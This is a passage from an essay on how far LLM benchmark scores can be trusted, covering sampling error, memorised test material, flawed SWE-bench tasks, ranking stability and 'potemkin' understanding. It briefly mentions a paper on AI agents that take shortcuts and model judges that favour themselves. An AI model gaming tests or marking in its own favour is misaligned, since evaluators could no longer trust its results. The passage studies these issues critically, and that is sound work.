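They don't expect every benchmark to satisfy the whole list, and they suggest that designers explain whatever they skip.

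### Sampling error

Statistics would have helped readers who compared GPT-5's 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population of questions that its designers could have asked. Another sample would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that variation. When each answer is simply right or wrong, it is

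SE = √(s(1 − s) / n),

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, this gives √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.

GPT-5's score is based on 477 of the 500 tasks, which gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* reports results on all 500, which gives a standard error of 1.9. The difference between the scores has a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.9²) ≈ 2.8 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either side of the observed gap. The results are therefore compatible with GPT-5 being anywhere from five points worse than Claude Opus 4.1 to almost six points better. Researchers comparing only overall scores would need about 90,000 tasks per model to detect a difference of 0.4 points.

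When models attempt the same questions, Miller recommends comparing their results question by question. This method is more sensitive because questions that are hard for both models add less noise. But even this method couldn't show that GPT-5's 0.4-point lead was more than chance. On 500 tasks, that lead amounts to two tasks. In the most favourable case, the models had the same result on the other 498. If each model were equally likely to win each of the remaining two, one model or the other would win both half the time.

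Larger gaps are stronger evidence of a real difference. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025), o3 scored 69.1%, which is 5.8 points below GPT-5. By the same calculation, the 95% interval for that gap runs from almost zero to about 11 points, so there is modest evidence that GPT-5 improved on o3, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The rise from GPT-4 Turbo's 2.8% to GPT-5's 74.9% is far too large for sampling error to explain.

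The formula probably understates the uncertainty because it assumes that the tasks are independent. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from only 12 projects, and a model that handles one project's code well may fix many of its bugs. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The standard error also doesn't cover differences in how companies run the benchmark, or the flawed tests that OpenAI later found. Adding more tasks of the same kind would make the score more precise but wouldn't correct those problems.

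### What a score of 90% supports

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of 1,000 school mathematics problems. The table below lists conclusions people could draw from that result, from weakest to strongest. Each generally needs the assumptions above it as well as its own.

| Claim | Extra assumption |
|---|---|
| The model answered 90% of these questions correctly. | The answer key and the marking are accurate. |
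| It will do as well on similar questions. | The questions are a fair sample of their kind, and the model hadn't already seen them. |
| It will do as well if the wording and numbers change. | Its method doesn't depend on familiar phrasing or convenient numbers. |
| It can do school mathematics. | The questions cover the whole subject, and the errors aren't concentrated in a few topics. |
| It can reason mathematically. | The same ability carries over to other kinds of problem, and the score doesn't mainly reflect another skill. |
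| It understands number. | Success of this kind either amounts to understanding or would be very unlikely without it. |

The standard error here is slightly under one point, so the model's accuracy on similar questions is probably between 88% and 92%. That range doesn't show whether the claims lower down are true. Researchers can test most of the other assumptions by writing new questions, changing the numbers in old ones, or marking each topic separately, but the evidence needed for the assumption about understanding depends on what someone means by "understanding".

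Bean and colleagues similarly consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They are more cautious about using it as evidence of logical reasoning. GSM8K's designers attributed the problems' difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so a low score could come from weakness in either. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes.

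### Exams designed for people

A teacher who sees a child score 90% on the same problems can reasonably conclude more than the score alone shows, because children who solve word problems can nearly always count and haven't read millions of worked solutions. An exam doesn't have to check either of these things, because its designers know what kind of candidate will take it. A short exam also works because people tend to misunderstand a subject in a limited number of ways, an idea that researchers have stated formally.

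A language model may have a different combination of strengths and weaknesses than a person does. GPT-5 scored almost perfectly on AIME, yet it miscounted the letters in "blueberries", though perhaps only when the fast model was answering. Few people who excel at AIME would make that mistake, so no one designing a contest for them would think to test for it.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, argue that an exam score has its usual meaning only for the population on which the exam's designers calibrated it. This limit applies to people too, which is why nobody would use the SAT, an American university admissions test, to assess young children. Sühr and colleagues argue that the meaning may not carry over to a model, either because the questions relate differently to the trait or because the trait, as psychologists define it for people,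 does not exist in the model.

They propose checking for measurement invariance, which means that a test works in the same way for different groups. Let X be someone's answers, ξ the trait and g the group. A test is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait, where F describes how likely the various answers are. In other words, people and models with the same level of the trait should have the same chances of giving each answer. If they don't, equal scores needn't indicate equal levels of the trait.

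Personality tests show how a score can mislead. They often include pairs of opposite statements, which researchers score in opposite directions on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that answers 4 to everything gets a 4 on one statement and a 2 on its opposite, for an average of 3. Human averages on one widely used test lie between 2.89 and 3.66, so the model appears to have an ordinary human personality even though it has contradicted itself. According to *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), researchers who gave a personality test to three models found that they strongly tended to agree with statements whatever their direction.

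That evidence applies less directly to mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. A model that scores 90% did answer 90% of the questions correctly, and its score may predict success on similar questions very well. But a teacher can infer a student's other abilities from the same score by using background knowledge about people, and that knowledge doesn't carry over to a model.

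### What an average hides

A single score also doesn't show how a model's successes and failures are distributed. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a broad knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. On those two subjects combined, a model that correctly answers 90% of the law questions and 50% of the chemistry questions would score 84%, while a model with those percentages reversed would score 56%. The gap comes entirely from how many questions the designers happened to include on each subject.

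Scores can vary widely even within one subject. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54% but scores on individual topics ranged from 27% to 74%. The paper introduces an automatic method for finding weaknesses at a much finer level. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. Software then gives each component a short description, such as "Mathematical addition operator in calculations".

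For each concept, Bohacek and colleagues calculate an average score in which a question counts for more if it activates the concept more strongly. Suppose a model gets one question wrong and two right, and a concept's activation is 0.8 on the wrong answer, 0.2 on one of the right answers and zero on the other. The model's ordinary score is 67%, but its score for the concept is

(0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 + 1 × 0) / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0) = 20%.

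The method was applied to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on ten benchmarks. The model did well on concepts related to programming and offering help, but badly on those related to time, palindromes and politely refusing a request.

The method can also show what a benchmark fails to test, by measuring how strongly its questions activate each concept. Across the ten benchmarks, 314 concepts were missing altogether, including one for explaining why the assistant needs more information. In a further analysis, Bohacek and colleagues found that SWE-bench had very little on compilation or computer security, which is consistent with none of its 12 projects being a compiler or a security tool. Even a score of 100% on SWE-bench would therefore be weak evidence about those parts of programming.

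These results are more useful for choosing what to test next than for judging what models can do. A low score for a concept may only mean that the concept tends to appear in hard questions, and the method can't detect a concept that the model doesn't represent at all. The concept descriptions can also mislead. One of Llama's apparent weaknesses was adjusting image contrast, although the model works only with text. That concept had responded to material such as Photoshop scripts and tutorials. Bohacek and colleagues studied only small open models, so their list of weaknesses may not apply to GPT-5 or its successors.

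### Prediction without agreement

If models with higher benchmark scores have reliably written better software, a company can use the scores to choose a model without knowing whether they reflect reasoning, knowledge or familiarity with the format. A benchmark can therefore be useful even if there is no agreed definition of what it is meant to measure. METR doesn't argue against using benchmarks to compare models, despite its findings about rejected fixes.

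*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) shows that test scores can be useful for prediction even without agreement about what the tests measure. Zhu studied 96 model configurations with scores on twelve benchmarks, four of which stood in for paid professional work. A statistical search for underlying factors found no sign that those four measured a distinct ability. Yet a summary of the other scores along several dimensions predicted results on the four slightly better than a single overall index did. This advantage reversed when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. He also predicted only benchmark scores, not results at work.

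Experiments can test whether a benchmark predicts anything useful. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) finds that common-sense tests are uneven predictors of how models perform on tasks that depend on interpreting language in context. Versions with the faulty questions corrected ranked the models in much the same order as the originals and predicted little better, so such corrections may do little for a benchmark's practical value.

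Predictions from benchmark scores are also less certain for new kinds of task or model. A company with records of how earlier models performed on its own code can check whether the scores predicted those results. For a task it has never tried, it has no such records and must rely on a view of what the scores measure and why that should matter for the task. The records may also become a poor guide if a new model reaches its score in a different way, for example because the answers were in its training data.

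## Memorised answers and training aimed at the test

Training data can raise a benchmark score in three ways without an equal gain in the underlying ability. The data may contain test questions word for word. It may contain near-duplicates of them, such as translations or paraphrases. Or it may contain no test questions but a great deal of practice at the same kind of task in the same format, which a search for copied questions will not detect.

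### How test material gets into training

Verbatim copies of benchmark material usually get into training data by accident. Developers pre-train models on large crawls of the web, and researchers tend to publish their benchmarks online, where copies spread. The material in SWE-bench Verified was public before the benchmark existed, because its tasks are old bugs from open-source projects that many developers use as training data. Developers can remove exact copies by searching the data for long runs of words that match the benchmark.

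That search misses near-duplicates. If a test question asks how many apples Sara has left after giving away 12 of her 30, a version about Tom's marbles has the same solution but few of the same words. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on AI agents that take shortcuts, cites research showing that string matching misses paraphrased questions, and that models can also learn test material from datasets that others have derived from a benchmark.

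Some developers check more thoroughly. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), researchers compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 questions from 12 groups of benchmarks, about five million pairs in all. They looked for identical passages, near-duplicates, and tasks that differed in wording but matched in meaning. A check like this covers only the tasks added at that stage, so it can't show what the model had already read in pre-training.

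Practice at the task is usually deliberate. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training, and they don't regard it as cheating. Some developers add question-and-answer exercises to pre-training, rewrite ordinary documents to look more like test questions, or choose the mixture of data that gives the best benchmark scores. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers ranked documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, trained a small classifier to recognise the top 10%, and kept the tenth of the text that it scored highest. A search for copied questions might find nothing to delete from such a dataset, even though every document was chosen because it resembles the test.

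### How much memorisation adds to a score

Suppose a model has memorised a share c of a benchmark's questions. It answers a fraction m of those correctly, and a fraction a of the rest. Its score is

S = c·m + (1 − c)·a.

Suppose a model saw 30% of a test's questions in training (c = 0.3), and answers 95% of those correctly (m = 0.95) and 60% of the unseen ones (a = 0.60). Its score is 0.285 + 0.420 = 0.705, or 70.5%, which overstates its accuracy on unseen questions by c(m − a), or 10.5 points. The same amount of memorisation would add only 1.5 points for a model that answers 90% of unseen questions correctly, so contamination raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores.

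The formula also shows how much memorisation it would take to explain a given rise. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best score has risen from 8% to 74.2%. If the models' ability hadn't improved, and they answered every memorised question correctly, they would have had to memorise (0.742 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 72% of the exam. That is an extreme assumption, though the later score also benefited from tools.

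Practice at the task doesn't fit into c, because it can raise accuracy on every question of that kind, seen or unseen. A further term t can stand for the gain from familiarity with the format and style:

S = c·m + (1 − c)·(a + t).

New questions in the old format eliminate the effect of memorised answers (c), but not the effect of training aimed at the test (t). Evaluators therefore need a separate test for each.

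### Questions a model can't have seen

The most direct way to remove memorised answers is to write new questions that match the old ones. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. Their paper, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, introduced GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to about 8% lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to show larger drops, which suggests they had memorised some of it.

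A drop of this kind measures the share of questions a model had memorised multiplied by the points it gained on them, so the drop alone can't tell us the share. An eight-point drop could mean that the model had memorised a fifth of the questions and gained 40 points on those, or four fifths and gained 10. It could also mean that the new questions were slightly harder, so the comparison depends on how well the writers matched the two sets.

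An exam held after a model's training has ended gives similar protection. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) soon after the contest in March. The olympiad requires full written proofs, and human experts marked the models' attempts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25%, and the other models all scored below 5%. Reasoning models were already doing far better on contests such as AIME, which require only a numerical answer.

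In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that an experimental system had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These problems, too, were new and required proofs. Of the publicly available models that the MathArena project tested on the same problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 13 points, not enough for a bronze.

Memorised answers are a poor explanation for either result, since both sets of problems were new. The March scores show that success at finding final answers had not carried over to writing proofs, which is a serious objection to treating AIME scores as a measure of general mathematical reasoning. The July scores show that this weakness wasn't a fixed limit of language models. Google DeepMind said it had given its system a curated collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and general advice on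 olympiad questions. That is training on the test task, yet the system produced correct proofs for new problems. Training for a test can therefore create a real ability as well as inflate a score, although a contest result doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond contests.

New contests are scarce, and their problems go online as soon as the contest ends. *BEYONDBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) avoids both difficulties by using software to generate problems on demand. The software covers 44 kinds of task, from simple arithmetic to Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. For puzzles with several solutions, it finds all of them and accepts any one.

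Srivastava and colleagues say that every task has more than 10^15 possible problems. Even if the training data contained 10^12 of them, a new problem would have at most a one in 1,000 chance of being among them. But elsewhere they give a figure of just over 10^12 for some of the logic puzzles, in which case the same amount of training data could include nearly every possible problem.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.21%. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower, and that of GPT-5 nano, the smallest version, was 43.95% lower. A model with tools can write a program to work through a long procedure, while a model without them has to carry out every step itself, so these drops are weak evidence about memorisation. The researchers accept that a model may learn general strategies from similar problems, which they count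 as genuine learning. But their software is public, so a developer could train a model on millions of problems from the same generator. A high score would then show that the model could solve that kind of puzzle, but it would be weaker evidence of reasoning in general.

### Small changes to old questions

Perturbation tests keep an old question but change details that should not matter. The best-known is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), in which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions, though the strongest lost little. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy much more, by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. For example, a problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the five.

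Those results are for models from 2024. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (December 2025), Dong, Zhang and colleagues reported a similar test that included GPT-5. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt, they produced a group of ten related prompts by rephrasing the request, adding a harmless extra requirement, or altering the requirement or the task. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of groups in which a model gets all ten right.

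GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts. Its reliable@10 was 18.3% lower in relative terms, at about 78%, the best result among 46 models. A late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped by 54.7%. Newer models are therefore much more consistent when prompts are reworded, but GPT-5 still failed at least one prompt in more than a fifth of the groups.

Part of the drop arises because the measure requires a model to pass all ten prompts. A model with a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 0.959^10 ≈ 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, so its result is compatible with no fall in its average accuracy. Some of the new prompts were also harder than the originals. For example, one changed the requirement from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words", which gives a model less room for error. The 78% figure is good evidence that GPT-5 was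 inconsistent, which matters to its users, but it isn't evidence that the model had memorised IFEval. Comparing its average accuracy on old and new prompts of equal difficulty would be a better test of memorisation.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI had audited the tasks that o3 could not solve consistently to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark.

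Most of the flaws the audit found caused the tests to reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the code, and in another 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. One task came from a change that had fixed three separate bugs, and its tests covered all three even though the description mentioned only one. Models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

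Flawed tests of this kind also reward memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet the unstated requirements. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description did not specify. The model's chain of thought included the detail that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter at around version 4.1.

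Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score, so contamination could affect enough tasks to account for a gain of that size. This doesn't prove that memorisation produced the gain, since earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

OpenAI then looked for contamination in other models. For each task, GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit details of the original fix from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while another model judged whether the answers contained anything new. All three reproduced parts of the original fix or the exact description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples but not how many tasks each model reproduced details for, so nobody can use its results to correct the published scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark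 "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. OpenAI later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but an audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so lenient that incomplete fixes could pass.

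The score of 80.3% is suspicious in itself. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 200 tasks were broken, about 30 of them with lenient tests. A model that passed every sound task and every lenient one would have solved about 561, but a score of 80.3% means solving 587. The best model must have passed at least two dozen tasks with some other fault, such as a hidden requirement. The score alone doesn't show whether it used the surrounding code to work out what the tests required or remembered the answers.

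### Practice at the task

Giving every model the same extra training can show how much of a score comes from practice, which testing with new questions can't. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models on the broad knowledge test MMLU and the maths test GSM8K. Among models pre-trained with the same amount of computing power, those from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage disappeared, mainly because the older models improved so much.

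They also checked whether the newer models had memorised the answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage in the usual format, where a model doesn't choose between lettered options. An advantage appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice in the style of MMLU. Practice at multiple-choice questions would explain why the advantage depended on the format, but memorised answers would not.

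The result for GSM8K is more ambiguous. Training on six hundred thousand mathematics problems may teach a model both mathematics and the format of the test, so the older models may have caught up by acquiring an ability the newer ones already had. The experiment shows that training with fairly little computing power could reproduce the newer models' advantage, but it does not show that the advantage was unreal. Because it controlled for computing power, it also does not show how much models gain from growing larger.

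The same question applies to reasoning models. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied small language models built for mathematics and versions that other groups had trained further for reasoning. In the published results for the larger of two sizes, seven billion parameters, the reasoning versions scored about 27 points higher on average than the original models. Wang and Heckel prepared all the models in the same way. They first used reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer to teach the format. They then had the models practise on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and rewarded whichever answer a model gave most often.

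After this preparation, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the output of a much stronger model, kept its lead. Models that prepared on half of a benchmark did about equally well on the other half, so the gain didn't depend on practising the particular questions. Much of what reinforcement learning added in these small models therefore seems to have been achievable with a short preparation. Frontier models receive far more reinforcement learning, and nobody has shown that such preparation would bring their base versions level with them.

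Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks training aimed at tests may explain why models do better on benchmarks than at work. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the models' economic impact seemed far behind their scores (*Ilya Sutskever*). He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second.

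Sutskever offered two possible explanations. The first, which he called whimsical, is that reinforcement learning might make models too narrowly focused. The second, which he discussed at greater length, concerns the choice of training tasks. For pre-training, developers used all the text they could get, but for reinforcement learning they have to decide which tasks to build. He suspects that they take inspiration from the benchmarks, often inadvertently, because they want good scores when they release a model.

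Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career. Sutskever agreed, and said that models are like the first student but more so, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. An employer couldn't tell these students apart by contest score alone, and would have to know how much each had practised or try them on something else.

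The explanation depends on two premises, that developers aim training at the tests and that models generalise poorly. If models generalised well, practice for programming contests would make them better programmers in other settings too. Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this obvious. He offered no measurements, however, and he described other companies' training partly from what he had heard. The experiments with additional training give some support to the first premise. Testing the second requires evidence from problems nobody could have prepared the models for, such as the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026.

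### When rankings remain informative

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who worked on the study of 56 models, accepts most of the criticisms of benchmarks but thinks they miss what benchmarks do well. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that scores don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that model rankings often do.

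His evidence comes mainly from image recognition. Researchers had competed for nearly a decade on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, so their models might have become fitted to its particular test images. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* reports that when Recht and colleagues built new test sets in 2019, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models barely changed. Other researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images, and made it as different from ImageNet as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order.

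Contamination doesn't change rankings when it affects all the models about equally. Suppose two models answer 60% and 65% of new questions correctly, and both have memorised 30% of the benchmark and get 95% of those questions right. By the formula for memorisation, they score 70.5% and 74.0%. Both scores are too high, but the better model still comes first. If only the weaker model has memorised anything, it scores 70.5% against the better model's 65% and wrongly ranks first.

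That condition held for ImageNet because everyone trained on the same images. Language models learn from different and mostly secret collections of text, so one model's training may have prepared it for a test much more than another's. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same training for the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this with 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The average rose from 0.51 to 0.74. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order about 87% of the time, up from about 76%.

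Zhang and colleagues excluded six benchmarks because of anomalies during the additional training, such as a failure to improve many of the models, so the method may work less well in general than these figures suggest. All 61 models had fewer than 14 billion parameters, and none was a frontier model. Outsiders can't freely retrain frontier models, so applying the method to them would require their developers' cooperation.

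Hardt also warns about leaderboards that combine many benchmarks, because adding weak models can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard sorts models by their average rank on three benchmarks. Model A beats model B on the first two and loses on the third, so A leads. Two weaker models then join, finishing last on the first two benchmarks but between B and A on the third. A's average rank is now (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 and B's is (2 + 2 + 1) / 3 ≈ 1.67, so B leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

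A ranking also depends on the benchmark's definition of success. In the rewording study, Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th in accuracy on the original prompts but 7th when models had to pass all ten versions of a prompt. Both rankings are valid, but someone who needs consistent results would choose differently from someone who needs a high average.

The last condition is that someone can still mark the answers. Hardt points out that as models overtake the people who evaluate them, researchers turn to other models as judges, and that these judges are biased in their own favour. Statistical methods can correct some of this bias using a small number of reliable human marks. But when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

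## Defining a concept correctly but failing to apply it

New questions can stop memorised answers from inflating a model's exam score, but they don't show whether the model can do the other things people expect of someone who passes. A student who can define a haiku as a three-line poem of five, seven and five syllables can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argued that a language model can define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

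Their main example concerns GPT-4o and the ABAB rhyme scheme. The model correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked separately whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly said no. The researchers argue that no human understanding of the concept could produce this combination of answers.

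### Why a short exam works for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule for sorting pieces of text. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions of a haiku and poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

f : X → {0, 1},

which assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. Every member of F_h other than f\* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

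Nobody can compare f with f\* on every string, but an exam doesn't have to, because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, a person can get the whole set right only if they understand the concept.

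Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways: they think the pattern is 5-8-5, or they think any three-line poem counts. A keystone set then needs only one question, which asks whether a particular 5-8-5 poem is a haiku. People with either misunderstanding would say "yes", so a person who says "no" must understand the concept correctly. But a model that rejected every poem would also say "no", and it would be wrong about every real haiku. Each real haiku would then be a potemkin, which is a case the model gets wrong despite answering the concept's keystone set correctly.

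If models can interpret a concept in the same ways as people (F_l = F_h), the definition of a keystone set applies to models unchanged, so an exam that works for people also works for models. If models can have interpretations that no person has, a perfect result on S no longer implies that f = f\*. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. They show that this condition is sufficient, but not that it is necessary, because an exam would also be valid if its questions happened to expose every non-human misunderstanding. Exam designers had no reason to look for such misunderstandings, so we shouldn't assume that their questions expose them all.

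*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* looks for such differences directly. It adapts a method that test designers use to find questions that work differently for different groups of students, such as men and women, and uses it to compare people with chatbots.

Even if models interpret concepts strangely, an exam score still predicts results on similar questions. It is less clear whether the score predicts performance on other kinds of task, which are usually what people want the model for.

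### How often the models failed

The experiment covered seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32 concepts were 12 literary techniques, 11 psychological biases and nine ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions. Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone, and 94.2% of the models' definitions were correct.

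The models then had to use the concepts in three ways. In classification, they decided whether an example fitted the concept, such as whether two words formed a slant rhyme (near rhyme). In generation, they produced an example that met extra conditions. In editing, they changed or completed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it. The dataset contains 3,159 labelled items.

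The potemkin rate measures how often a model fails at these tasks when it has defined the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version of the paper prints 0.44 for classification, but the seven models' rates in that version also average 0.55.)

The classification figure is easy to misread. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 represent guessing:

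potemkin rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

A rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got about 27% of the classification questions wrong. The generation and editing rates are not doubled, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. At least one critic has halved all three rates, which makes the generation and editing failures look half as common as they were. The detailed results show why this is wrong. Each model produced one example for each of the nine game theory concepts, and GPT-4o's rate of 0.78 matches seven failures out of nine, whereas half that rate would mean three and a half failures.

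The failures were uneven. The table shows the average share of tasks that the seven models got wrong. The classification figure is shown without the doubling.

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

### What could explain the failures

Without a human baseline, it is hard to know how many of these errors reflect a misunderstanding that only models have. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard for people, and they give examples of mistakes that no person who understood the concept would make. They chose those examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

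Some of the generation tasks look difficult. In game theory, a model might have to write a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. Sometimes every number in the table also had to be different. An economics student who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake, especially without checking the result, so the 71% failure rate in game theory is weak evidence that the models misunderstood the concepts. For literary techniques, the researchers randomly combined a theme, a required word and a condition such as using no adjectives. A model could write a good haiku and still break one of these conditions.

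The labels for psychological biases raise a different problem, because whether an anonymous post shows "catastrophizing" is partly a matter of opinion. The researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and hired psychologists to judge whether each post showed two particular biases. Three psychologists judged each case and the majority decided, so a two-to-one vote counted the same as a unanimous one. The models' answers differed from these labels 35% of the time, the highest classification error rate of the three domains. Yet psychologists rejected only 16% of the examples of the biases that the models wrote themselves. Ambiguous posts would explain that pattern better than a lack of understanding of the biases would.

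That leaves error rates of 21% and 27% in classifying examples from game theory and literature, where the labels are more reliable. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples, and the literary ones included recent competition poems that the models couldn't have seen in training. These errors are the study's best evidence that a model can define a concept correctly and still apply it poorly.

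The study also assumes that a definition is a keystone for people, which is doubtful because students often memorise definitions for an exam and can't apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated this objection and simulated stricter keystone sets, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood only if the model got ten further questions right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four added classifications.

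They call this gain modest, although the share more than doubled. The test is also strict. A model with a 91% chance of getting each question right would get all ten right only 0.91^10 ≈ 39% of the time. A result of 0.40 could mean that models mastered two fifths of the concepts completely, or that they were right about nine times in ten on all of them.

Under the formal framework, a careless mistake also counts as a misunderstanding. Since f must match f\* on every string, a poet who miscounts one syllable has, by definition, the wrong interpretation of a haiku. People often make such slips, so they would produce potemkins too. Researchers need a way to separate slips from misunderstandings, which is the problem of how performance relates to competence.

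### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail because it has a wrong but stable idea of a concept, or because it applies different ideas at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its own output and asked whether that output fitted the concept. They again doubled the rate of disagreement, so random guessing would score 1.

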